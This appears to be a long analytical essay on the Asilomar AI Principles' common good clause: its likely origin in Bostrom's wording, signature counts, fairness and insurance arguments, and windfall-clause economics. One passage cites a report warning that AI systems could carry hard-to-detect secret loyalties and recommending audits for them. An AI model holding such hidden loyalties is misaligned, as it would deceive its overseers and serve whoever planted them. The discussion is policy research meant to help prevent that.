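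Bill Hibbard, who has written about AI safety and ethics, was invited to FLI's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, he points out that he, David Hanson of Hanson Robotics and Ben Goertzel, who chairs a conference series on general AI, had argued in 2016 for openness about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work. If any of them had been invited, he writes, they could have made the case for a strong principle on transparency. Their three votes would not have been enough to adopt it, since each principle needed 90% support. But the lack of such a principle matters especially for the common good clause, because outsiders can hardly judge whom a superintelligence is meant to benefit if its developer keeps its purpose secret.

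The vote is good evidence that hardly anyone in a well-connected, safety-minded group objected to the clause in general terms. It is much weaker evidence about the views of AI researchers as a whole, and almost no evidence about those of the rest of humanity, who were not asked.

### Counting the signatures

After the conference FLI published the principles as an open letter that anyone could sign online. The total grew quickly at first:

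| Date | Total | AI and robotics researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2017 | over 1,500 | not given | not given |
| Undated text on FLI's page | 3,542 | 1,200 | 2,342 |
| FLI's counter | 5,720 | 1,797 | 3,923 |

The first figure comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the split in the last row comes from the Wikipedia article. The totals of 3,542 and 5,720 both come from the Future of Life Institute's page for the principles. The counter at the top of the page shows 5,720, while a sentence further down still gives the older figures of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others. Anyone who quotes a total of about 3,500 probably took it from that sentence. The page is dated 11 August 2017, although people had been signing since January.

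By the end of January 2017 the principles already had more than a quarter of their current signatures. AI and robotics researchers make up a little under a third of the total, so most signatories come from outside the field that the principles are mainly about. Still, 1,797 researchers signed, more than ten times the number of people at the Asilomar conference, and their support is the best sign that the principles had some appeal beyond it.

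The Asilomar principles have about as many signatories as FLI's 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which has 5,218. FLI's 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models has 31,810, and its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has 106,385. By then far more people had heard of advanced AI, and both texts made a single demand, which is easier to publicise than a list of 23 principles.

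A signature is weaker evidence of support for the common good clause than the vote at the conference, because attendees judged each principle separately, while signatories could only endorse the whole list. Somebody who cared only about privacy (Principle 12) or autonomous weapons (Principle 18) could sign without thinking about the common good clause (Principle 23).

Some signatories had reservations about particular principles. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but told FLI that it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He thought this distracted from likelier problems, such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill people. Given that concern, a principle about superintelligence can't have been his main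 reason for signing.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the pioneers of deep learning, came much closer to the idea behind the clause when he commented on Principle 15, on shared prosperity. He considered it one of the greatest dangers that people might use AI irresponsibly or for personal gain, and he thought violent and unequal societies were more prone to misuse any powerful technology. He therefore saw sharing the benefits as a safety measure. Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion for a different reason, the race between developers.

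### Who signed, and in what capacity

The best-known signatories are the physicist Stephen Hawking and Musk, who later founded the AI laboratory xAI. Others include the Dutch politician Kees Verhoeven, the British technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub and Anthony Romero, the executive director of the American Civil Liberties Union. FLI quotes several researchers who signed, including Bengio, Weld, Rossi, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. It also quotes Guruduth Banavar, who was then a vice president at IBM.

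The attendance list does not reliably show who signed. Hawking, Verhoeven and Goldstaub signed but are not on it. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Legg and Sutskever were at Asilomar, but that alone does not show that they signed. They may each have been among the tenth who withheld support from one principle or another, and even a person who voted for all 23 had to sign separately.

Everyone signed as an individual. Banavar's signature did not commit IBM to the principles, and Romero's did not make them a policy of the American Civil Liberties Union. This matters more for the common good clause than for most of the list. A researcher acting alone can follow the principle on research culture by being open and cooperative with colleagues, but no single employee decides for whose benefit a company develops a superintelligence. Directors, shareholders or governments make that decision, and none of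 them was asked to sign the open letter on behalf of their institutions.

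## Did the Asilomar clause come from the Oxford principle?

Very probably it did, although the Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears never to have named a source for the clause. The main evidence is the wording. The two sentences match up phrase by phrase:

| Element | Common good principle (2014) | Common good clause (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Superintelligence" | "Superintelligence" |
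| Restriction | "should be developed only" | "should only be developed" |
| Benefit | "for the benefit of all of humanity" (comes first) | "for the benefit of all humanity" (comes second) |
| Ideals | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" (comes second) | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" (comes first) |
| Contrast | none | "rather than one state or organization" |

Bostrom's sentence has 21 words. The clause uses all of them except one "of" and adds six words at the end. It also moves "only", but this makes no practical difference, since a project has to meet both conditions under either wording.

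The new ending probably forced the change in order. Adding "rather than one state or organization" to the end of Bostrom's sentence would have contrasted a state with a set of ethical ideals, which makes no sense. The words about humanity had to move to the end so that the contrast could follow them. Adding the phrase therefore explains nearly all of the difference between the two texts, and there is no need to suppose that the drafters ranked ideals above benefits.

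### What the added words change

The 2017 ending, "rather than one state or organization", is logically redundant, because Bostrom's sentence already rules out a superintelligence built for one state's benefit. It shifts the emphasis from who should gain to who must not be the only one to gain, and it names the two kinds of actor most likely to try. This makes some breaches easier to recognise. A critic may need only a government's announcement that it is building the system for national supremacy, whereas a critic who relies on Bostrom's wording may have to argue about how the project affects billions of people.

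The ending may also make the clause a little more lenient. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence partly to help everyone and partly to enrich its shareholders. Read literally, "only for the benefit of all of humanity" rules out the second motive, even though Bostrom meant to leave room for commercial incentives. The clause keeps "only", but its ending suggests a narrower objection to one organization benefiting instead of everyone else. On that reading, the shareholders may gain as long as the rest of humanity is meant to gain too.

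Bostrom had already considered the idea behind the ending. In his 2005 note on singletons, he wrote that a single state or elite group might win and act selfishly, but he did not mention either in the common good principle.

### How much the shared wording proves

Some of the overlap is weak evidence that the clause came from the Oxford principle. Benefiting all of humanity was a common ambition in AI by 2017, and OpenAI's founding statement had expressed a similar ambition in December 2015. The phrase "common good" is also old. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), draft guidelines from the engineers' professional body, cites a 1992 essay called "The Common Good" in a chapter on building values into machines.

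The phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" is much harder to attribute to chance, because there are many ordinary ways to express the idea, such as human values, common morality, or principles that most people accept. The rest of the Asilomar list uses other terms, such as "human values" in Principle 10 and "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity" in Principle 11. The word "superintelligence" appears nowhere else on the list, and nearby principles refer to "advanced AI". Principle 15 has "all of humanity" where the clause has "all humanity". The clause reads as if somebody wrote it elsewhere and then added it to the list, although some unevenness is normal in a list that many people revised.

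Someone writing the clause independently would have had to use the same unusual phrase, pair it with the same second condition, add no third, restrict both with "only", and give the result the same name. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but all of them together are very unlikely to be. Bostrom presented the principle as his own proposal, and the earlier texts that lead up to it, his 2003 paper and Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, express related ideas in quite different words, so he and the Asilomar drafters probably didn't copy a common source.

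Principle 5 may also draw on the same part of the book. It calls on teams to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Bostrom raised that problem at the start of his section on collaboration, which ends with the common good principle. But Principle 5 doesn't use his wording, and many people had the same worry by 2017, so the similarity is weak evidence at most.

The drafters could easily have known Bostrom's sentence, since he and several of his colleagues were at Asilomar. Accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) often list him as a scientific adviser too, but this adds little evidence that the clause came from him. Advisers do not necessarily write an organisation's documents, and FLI's account of the drafting does not mention him.

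The psychologist Joshua Greene came close to making the connection when he spoke to Conn in July 2017. He called Principle 1 "a bookend to the common good principle", which makes sense only if he meant the last principle on the list. That was Bostrom's name applied to FLI's clause, though Greene could have just added "principle" to the clause's heading. He also mentioned Bostrom's book, but credited it with a related point, that nobody yet knows who will get the most powerful AI first. So at least one attendee thought of *Superintelligence* when he discussed the clause. He did not say the clause came from the book, though this would have been a natural place to say so if he knew.

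### The engineers' earlier quotation

On 13 December 2016, 23 days before the Asilomar conference opened, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems published the draft guidelines for public comment. The chapter on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities rather than skill at a single task) quotes Bostrom twice.

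At the end of the chapter, the IEEE committee quotes Bostrom's sentence in full, calls it the common good principle, cites page 254 of his book, and encourages developers to adopt it as a norm. In the chapter's introduction, the committee applies the same words to "future highly capable transformative AI systems", which could include systems less capable than superintelligence. So a committee of engineers and other experts recommended the principle in print, and credited it to Bostrom, before FLI published its own version. This was a candidate recommendation, open to comment until 6 March 2017, and did not bind the IEEE's members.

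FLI might have taken the sentence from this draft rather than from the book. Two of the Asilomar organisers, Richard Mallah and Francesca Rossi, sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative, and Rossi was also a scientific adviser to FLI. Two other people on the Asilomar programme, Huw Price and Irakli Beridze, had worked on a different chapter of the draft. FLI says it reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI while planning the conference. It doesn't name the reports, but the IEEE draft is the kind it describes.

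The word "of" is another clue. In the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 28*, his sentence has "all of humanity". The IEEE committee quoted it as "all humanity", which is also the clause's wording, so the clause contains every word of the IEEE's version. But "of" is easy to drop. The committee dropped it from what it presented as a direct quotation, and somebody at FLI could have done the same with the book.

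The timing makes the IEEE route less likely. FLI's organisers had drafted a list and surveyed the attendees before the conference began. The IEEE document, published in mid-December, would have reached them late in this process, unless Mallah or Rossi had shared an earlier draft.

If FLI had worked closely from the chapter, one would also expect more of it to appear in the Asilomar principles. The IEEE committee recommended review boards for projects that aim at very capable AI. It wanted researchers to cultivate a "safety mindset" and to build systems that are "safe by design", meaning that they should need no extra precautions as long as everything goes to plan. It also wanted AI that its operators could shut down or modify. None of these proposals appears among the 23 principles. The chapter was evidently not a model for the list, though FLI could still have taken just one sentence from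 it.

A simpler explanation is that both documents came from the same small circle. The chapter cites work by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong and Stuart Russell, who were all at Asilomar, and by Janos Kramar, who helped organise the conference. Many people in this circle knew Bostrom's book and did not need the IEEE to point them to the sentence. Even if the clause did come through the IEEE, its source would still be Bostrom, because the committee gave his name and the page number.

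The later versions of the guidelines can't have been a source for the Asilomar principles, because they came out afterwards. The catalogue entry for the second version, Explore AI Ethics' *IEEE* (2017), dates it to December 2017 and credits more than 250 contributors, compared with just over 100 for the first. The final text of 2019, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition*, has eleven chapters on subjects such as well-being, personal data and law, but none on general AI or superintelligence. By then the IEEE had dropped the chapter that recommended Bostrom's principle, though parts of that chapter may have survived elsewhere in the text.

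### What FLI and Oxford left out

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) names no source for any of the 23 principles, so its failure to name one for the common good clause gives less reason for suspicion. Its account of the drafting quotes nine comments from researchers on six of the principles, but none on the common good clause. FLI's silence would be just as natural if an attendee had written the clause from scratch. The organisers may also have found it awkward to credit one sentence to a man who was present when they were presenting the whole list as the joint work of everyone there.

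Oxford's silence is more surprising. The Research Excellence Framework is a national exercise that grades the research of British universities, partly on its effects outside academia. For the 2021 round, Oxford's philosophers submitted a case study on the effects of Bostrom's book and the work of his institute between 2014 and 2020. The University of Oxford's *AI*, as the case study is called for short, covers a wide range of effects:

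- The book had sold over 250,000 copies and had appeared in 31 languages.
- A House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI after hearing evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of Bostrom's colleagues.
- A House of Lords committee heard from Bostrom himself, then recommended more doctoral places in AI and asked funders to make applicants consider how others might misuse their research.
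- Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI, said that Bostrom's work had fed into its decisions.

The submission does not mention Asilomar, FLI or the common good principle, although one of its authors became interested in superintelligence through Bostrom's book and wrote a book of her own as a result.

A university has good reason to claim as much influence as it can in such a document, and a list of principles with several thousand signatures would have been an attractive example. At least six of the eight researchers named in the submission had been at the Asilomar conference, so ignorance can't explain the omission. But the form allowed about 750 words for the details of the impact and about ten sources to corroborate them. Oxford could cite the published reports of the parliamentary inquiries,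 whereas FLI had credited nobody, which left little to support a claim about the clause except the resemblance between two sentences. Oxford may also have thought that a non-binding list would impress the assessors less than a recommendation from Parliament.

The omission is therefore only weak evidence about whether somebody adapted Bostrom's sentence. It does count against the stronger claim that his institute campaigned to get the principle onto FLI's list. If the institute had campaigned successfully, the University of Oxford would probably have wanted to include that, and the institute's own report on the conference would have been another obvious place to mention it. Neither document credits the institute with any part in the drafting.

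### How certain the connection is

Documents show that Bostrom published his sentence more than two years before the conference and that the IEEE committee reprinted it under his name a few weeks before it. They also show that he attended the conference and that two of its organisers sat on the executive committee of the IEEE initiative.

The inference that somebody adapted the clause from Bostrom's sentence is very strong. The wording matches so closely that probably only an older text with the same phrases could overturn it. It is fair to call the clause an adaptation of the common good principle, but the evidence does not show that Bostrom wrote it.

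There is no public record of who proposed the clause, or whether that person worked from the book, the IEEE draft or memory. It is also not known who wrote the new ending, whether Bostrom had any part in it, or how many of the people who voted for the clause recognised his words. FLI's early drafts and the notes from the breakout groups, if they still exist, could probably settle most of this.

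## Why declare the principle before anyone can build superintelligence?

Whoever brought Bostrom's sentence to Asilomar also followed his advice about timing. In 2014 he wanted people to state the common good principle long before anyone could break it. People agree more easily while nobody knows who will win the race to build superintelligence, and a norm accepted early has more time to become entrenched.

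The argument needs both reasons. People would agree now because they don't know who will win, but that ignorance won't last. If the norm has not taken hold by the time a winner is in sight, the agreement may disappear too.

Bostrom also pointed out that an early promise costs a firm little. A firm that pledges to share only its profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year will almost certainly never have to pay, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such unlikely outcomes. The detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) likewise depends on firms committing before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. But a promise that costs nothing is poor evidence that the signer will keep it, and Bostrom conceded that such pledges would be valuable only to the extent that others could trust them.

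### Greene and the veil of ignorance

Joshua Greene made much the same argument in his interview with Conn six months after the conference. He places people's values on a scale from individualist (my rights and my freedom) through tribalist (my group) to universalist (everybody). He said most people call themselves universalists but mean it only up to a point. They wouldn't want to do anything terrible to humanity, but they regard giving away a large part of their money as a personal preference. Greene reads the Asilomar principles as treating advanced AI like clean water and the atmosphere, which many people think belong to everyone, no matter who gets there first.

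He connected this with the veil of ignorance, which he credited to the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. It holds that fair terms are those people would choose without knowing their place in society. Rawls imagined people who don't know their class, social status or natural talents, but real people do know these things, so a selfish person may not care what he would have chosen without that knowledge. With superintelligence, some of the ignorance is real. People might bet on one country or company over another, but Greene said that nobody really knew who would get the power first. Even a purely selfish person in 2017 therefore had some reason to accept fair terms.

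Greene called the common good principle "fairly straightforward". He thought the "real practical significance" of declaring it was to establish norms and expectations "while the veil is still mostly on", before anyone had a strong selfish interest in flouting them. He said most people are comfortable saying that humanity's most powerful creation should serve the common good, but they might feel differently once they held that power.

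It is less clear how an expectation would restrain an owner who wants to keep a superintelligence for himself. Greene's remarks on responsibility suggest one way. He describes engineers who say their job is to make the system work, managers who say theirs is to meet the quarterly goals, and lawmakers who leave the problem to a commission. Those excuses are harder to use if everyone accepted the norm years earlier, and the owner may need help from people who accepted it. Greene also wanted suitable institutions to be in place by then, and the principle alone can't create them.

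### Risk, insurance and abundance

Bostrom and colleagues gave a fuller version of the argument in 2018, designed to work for people with very different views about equality. They ask which way the prospect of superintelligence should move a person's opinion, whatever that opinion is now. A libertarian may think that states should redistribute very little today and still agree that the case for sharing would be stronger in a world with superintelligence.

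Part of their case is the fairness argument from Bostrom's book, that people who bear the risk are owed part of the gain. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. The 2018 paper generalises the idea into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. Such compensation matters most when nobody could pay for the actual harm, for instance because the victims would be dead, which is a good reason to settle the terms in advance. Bostrom and colleagues caution that many risky experiments also benefit other people, so charging innovators for the risk without crediting them for the benefit could give them worse incentives than ignoring both.

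The 2018 paper's veil-of-ignorance argument is about insurance. Bostrom's galaxy example had already made the point that most people value extra wealth less the more they have, and the paper extends this to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although the average is one life either way. So most actors would do better under a scheme that redistributes some of the gains and leaves individuals a decent degree of control over their own lives.

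Ordinary investment can't easily serve the same purpose. Investors can't buy shares in a start-up that is still secret. A country that depends on one industry can't quickly switch to another, and by the time a new kind of asset is visibly rising in value, latecomers may have missed most of the gain.

Superintelligence might also make the world so rich that generosity costs almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues call this possibility "cornucopia". In their illustration, 5% of world output pays for a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person, along with futuristic healthcare and other goods. The income alone would come to about $300 trillion a year for 7.6 billion people, nearly four times world output in 2017. For 5% to cover that, world output would have to grow to about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on the measure. The same share of output in 2017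 would have given each person about $530.

Growth of that size takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that rate would take about two centuries. But the economist Robin Hanson has argued that after machines reach human-level intelligence, output might double every year or even every month.

In a world that rich, whether the winner gave anything away would matter more than whether it gave 1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call such a small guaranteed minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They suggest two ways to get it. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or a single dominant actor could be at least slightly generous.

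Cornucopia strengthens the case for an early norm, because the winner would have to give up very little to follow it. But this kind of generosity doesn't guarantee much. A company could pay everyone $40,000 a year while keeping 95% of world output and all of the power, and everyone would then depend on it to keep paying.

### A prize of 100 units

Suppose two rivals compete for 100 units of wealth, and each values wealth at its square root. The whole prize is worth 10 to either rival, and half is worth 7.07. If the winner takes everything and the odds are even, each has an expected value of 5. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each is certain of 7.07. Both therefore prefer to share, although neither cares about the other. Harsanyi's approach favours sharing because it gives the higher average value, and Rawls's does because the loser gets 50 units instead of none.

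Suppose one rival pulls ahead. For the leader, refusing to share is worth 10 times its chance of winning. Once that chance passes about 71%, refusing is worth more than the 7.07 it would get from sharing.

The main objection to the early-norm argument is that everyone will support the principle until somebody gains an advantage. A reader raised it in *Superintelligence 28* in 2015 and blamed human nature, which had little chance of becoming more altruistic in time. But nobody's character changes in the example, where the leader refuses at 75% for the same selfish reason that it agreed at 50%. Another reader thought that even a leader that didn't want riches would have to suppress its rivals, because several centres of power would almost certainly end up in a cyberwar or outright war.

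The 71% figure depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If the rivals valued wealth in direct proportion to its amount, as a utilitarian might value galaxies, the leader would refuse to share equally once its chance passed 50%. If they were much easier to satisfy, and valued wealth at its tenth root, the leader would accept equal sharing until its chance reached about 93%.

A leader who refuses an equal split may still want some other deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sets out the general rule. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.) If two parties dislike risk and their fortunes don't rise and fall together, some risk-sharing deal exists in principle that both prefer to no deal. In the example, the smallest certain shares that each side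 would accept are:

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 units | 25 units |
| 71% | 50 units | 8 units |
| 80% | 64 units | 4 units |
| 95% | 90 units | 0.25 units |

At 80%, any deal that gives the leader between 64 and 96 units suits both sides. So the objection is too strong if it means that all sharing ends as soon as somebody leads. But the terms get steadily worse for the rival as the leader's odds improve, and a leader who is certain to win has no selfish reason to give anything. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* observes that deals people make in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power, and that this changes once the ignorance ends.

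The table also leaves out everyone who could never win. The village in Azerbaijan isn't going to build a superintelligence, so it has no chance of winning that it could trade for a share, and two selfish rivals could divide the 100 units without giving it any. The insurance argument only supports sharing among possible winners. Extending that sharing to "all humanity", as the common good clause does, requires the argument about risk or the argument that the winner will give up little by being generous.

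### What an entrenched norm would have to do

A norm could still keep a leader to an equal split if refusing carried a penalty. Suppose a leader who refuses loses 1 on the same scale of value, perhaps because staff resign or allies turn away. The leader then keeps to the split until its chance of winning reaches about 81%. If the loss is 3, the leader always does better with the split, because even certain victory is then worth only 7. The norm can therefore work on a selfish leader, but only if there is some way to penalize a winner who breaks it.

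A decisive strategic advantage removes most of the ways outsiders could do this. The leader's own people might still object, but Bostrom and colleagues note that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. They also warn that existing agreements might weaken if events move very quickly.

Committing early also has dangers. Forethought worries that people could accept hugely consequential terms before they are wise enough, in a world where those who lose their wealth can't earn it back by working. It recommends requiring the parties to show they understand the deal, capping how much of their future resources they can stake, and allowing deals to be voided if they were clearly misconceived at the time. Bostrom and colleagues similarly want principles and laws that can adapt to new circumstances. The common good clause avoids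 most of this danger because it is vague enough for people to decide later what "widely shared ethical ideals" requires, although a leader looking for an excuse can exploit that vagueness.

### Would firms keep an early pledge?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are more hopeful about leaders. They added a windfall clause to the 2013 race model, in which precautions slow a team down and enmity measures how much it minds a rival's success. Under the clause, the winner gives a fixed share of its prize to good causes. They call a firm's dislike of these gifts "donation enmity", which is 0 if the firm values the gifts as highly as its own profits and 1 if it considers them as bad as a disaster.

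Firms can gain from such a pledge because it makes the race safer. If the winner gives most of the prize away, firms lose less by coming second, so they have less reason to skimp on safety. The paper's main example has two firms, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability (µ) of 2. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58, where 1 is the value of a safe victory. If both pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero and each firm's expected payoff is 1 minus its donation enmity. They therefore gain by signing as long as donation enmity is below about 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and this limit rises to about 0.67.

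Bova and colleagues compared firms that sign a pledge before anyone knows who is ahead with firms that choose one after everyone's capabilities are public. They found that the second group often has a stronger incentive to sign. They concluded that firms that had signed early would rarely want to withdraw, although the leader would want a weaker pledge.

That conclusion holds for dangerous races, but the model's formulas contradict it in the main example. An informed leader may want some pledge, but not the one it has already signed. Suppose the leader's AI would be 80% safe without any pledge, so that having no pledge is worth 0.8 to the leader, and its donation enmity is 0.3. Pledging 26% of the prize would be enough to make its AI fully safe, and would be worth 0.92. But keeping an early pledge of 100% is worth only 0.7, so the leader would prefer having no pledge to keeping that one.

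In the two-firm example, with the same donation enmity, the leader would prefer to drop the full pledge about 68% of the time. This includes the 56% of cases where it is so far ahead that it can be fully safe anyway, and the pledge only costs it money. With five firms, enmity of 1 and µ of 1, the leader would want to drop the pledge in only about one in 400 races. So the pledge is least secure when one firm has a large lead, which is the situation most relevant to the common good clause. Bova and colleagues suggest that firms might renegotiate, but they left this out of the model. If firms did renegotiate, the pledge might shrink instead of collapsing, much as the rival's share shrinks in the table.

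The model also rests on several strong assumptions. Only one firm can win, and the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to fear a rival that stayed out. Precautions always slow a firm down. A disaster destroys the value of the prize for everyone, and no firm can earn windfall profits without risking a disaster. Bova and colleagues did not examine the case where each firm knows only its own strength when it chooses a pledge, because an offer to sign could then reveal how strong the firm was.

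Above all, the model assumes that the winner pays. A winner with any donation enmity would gain by keeping the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, but they don't specify a method that would work against a firm that powerful. They also leave competitors other than firms, and pledges across borders, to later research. The model therefore can't resolve the 2015 reader's doubt about whether a company or state that had already won would honour the common good clause.

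## What would a developer or a state have to do to comply?

The Asilomar principles do not define the terms of the common good clause or appoint anyone to settle disputes about them. A developer who wants to comply therefore has to decide what the clause requires, as does anyone judging whether the winner of a race has honoured it.

The clause applies to superintelligence, but a developer usually can't know in advance whether a particular project will produce one. By the time a system qualifies, the developer has already built it. Compliance therefore has to begin with any project that might produce a superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that deals with the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AI had reached AGI,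 but the clause provides for no such committee.

### Whose ideals are "widely shared"?

By the simplest test, an ideal is widely shared if most people hold it. Many people who endorsed the clause might dislike the results. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AI project, only 31% thought so. A view about government isn't quite an ethical ideal, but a developer who built a superintelligence to keep strongmen in power could cite the 64% as evidence of complying with the clause.

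A stricter test would count only ideals that nearly every moral tradition accepts, such as honesty and the relief of suffering. These ideals settle few disputes. For example, almost everyone values both liberty and safety, but people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more might resolve some of these disagreements, but only once somebody can build a machine that works out what they would want.

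Bill Hibbard raised this problem within a month of the conference, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. Principles 10 and 11 call for AI to conform with human values. Hibbard objected that people have conflicting interests and disagree about abstract values, and asked how anyone would balance the values of competing humans. He didn't discuss the common good clause, but the same question applies to its phrase "widely shared ethical ideals". He argued that unless the public can see what AI systems are for, it has to trust technology elites to resolve such ambiguities reasonably, and that many people in history did not deserve that kind of trust.

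Hibbard refused to sign the principles because they did not require developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems. He considered Principles 7 and 8 much too narrow, since they cover only the reasons an AI caused harm and the explanation of judicial decisions. He answered the objection that openness would teach bad people how to build dangerous AI by saying that respectable companies hide things too, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. He also thought that data mattered more than algorithms, and that governments could find secret projects by their heavy use of processors, bandwidth and electricity. He accepted that a developer might lose its competitive advantage by being open, but thought the stakes for humanity outweighed this.

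A developer can meet one of his two demands without meeting the other. To check whether a developer complies with the clause, outsiders mainly need to know the system's purpose, meaning what it aims at and whose instructions it follows. They don't need the model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and splitting them among several governments, which would make it harder for the United States to take over the system alone.

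But a published purpose is of little use if it isn't the real one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and recommends that AI projects audit systems for them. Auditors would probably need to see much of the means, even if the public saw only the purpose. Hibbard's demand therefore looks about right for disclosure to inspectors but excessive for disclosure to the public. The demand would also let the developer choose the ideals, although everyone could see what the developer had chosen.

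### Sixty dollars each

On Bostrom's own reading, a company has to do very little to meet the benefit condition. He suggested in *Superintelligence* that a firm could adopt the common good principle and still pay its owners all profits up to, say, a trillion dollars a year. If the firm made $1.5 trillion in a year, its owners would keep $1 trillion and humanity would get $500 billion. That is about $60 for each of 8.2 billion people, or a month's income for someone who lives on two dollars a day.

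Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors worked the idea out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, which FHI published in 2020. They treat profits as a windfall when they reach about 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Their illustrative rates work like tax brackets:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
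| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. When O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to leave the first bracket, and they found no firm in history that had reached the 20% bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output. The 1% bracket exists partly to let firms and the bodies that distribute the money get used to small payments. Those payments would also make it harder for a firm to argue later that it had never meant the promise to be binding.

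The brackets avoid two problems with a flat threshold of a trillion dollars. Once a firm reaches a flat threshold, its shareholders gain nothing from another dollar of earnings, whereas under the brackets the firm always keeps at least half of each additional dollar. A flat threshold also does not adjust for economic growth. A trillion dollars is a little under 1% of world output today, but it would be less than 0.02% in the "cornucopia" that Bostrom and his colleagues imagined in 2018, where a fairly ordinary firm might earn that much.

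Under the brackets, however, a firm would give away less. If world output is $110 trillion, a firm with profits of $1.5 trillion would give away about $90 billion, or $11 per person instead of $60.

The money also needs a suitable recipient. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether every country or every person should get the same amount, or whether poorer countries should get more. One of their precedents shows why the choice of recipient matters. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor, whom the Congolese had not chosen, refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

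### Could directors sign, and would it do harm?

Directors have to act in their company's interests, so O'Keefe and his co-authors needed to show that directors could lawfully promise such gifts. They concentrated on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there allow reasonable corporate donations and use the limit on tax deductions for donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative rates, a firm's donations would exceed that limit once its profits exceeded about 1.9% of world output.

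They argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm makes it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options were probably reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, although he made more than $5.3 billion when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013.

In their example, a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, and would owe $488 billion a year if it did. If the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, the promise has a present cost of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The cost is this low only because the windfall is unlikely and decades away. With a 50% chance and a five-year wait, the same method gives a cost of about $1.4 trillion. The promise might still be lawful, since the firm's expected profits would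 also be far larger, but its directors would struggle to justify it as an inexpensive way to gain goodwill.

The economic objections are harder to answer. In the online discussion *FHI Report*, the commenter Larks, who had worked as an equity analyst, described a project that returns 20% before tax. Corporate tax of 25% and a windfall payment of 50% would reduce that to 5%, which is almost certainly less than the firm pays for its capital. The firm would drop the project and society would lose the benefits. This example uses the top rate, which applies only to profits above 10% of world output. At the 20% rate the project would still return 11%, so the firm might well go ahead.

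Larks also cited the Chamley-Judd result, a well-known economic argument that taxing investment to redistribute wealth slows long-run growth and so makes everyone poorer. O'Keefe conceded that the 2020 report had not adequately addressed these points and that a windfall clause would discourage some innovation, but he thought the benefits probably outweighed this loss. He also argued that a firm on course for a windfall from AI would probably be imposing large risks on other people. He compared the clause to a petrol tax that pays for road repairs, which is a decent policy even though it doesn't measure wear on the roads exactly.

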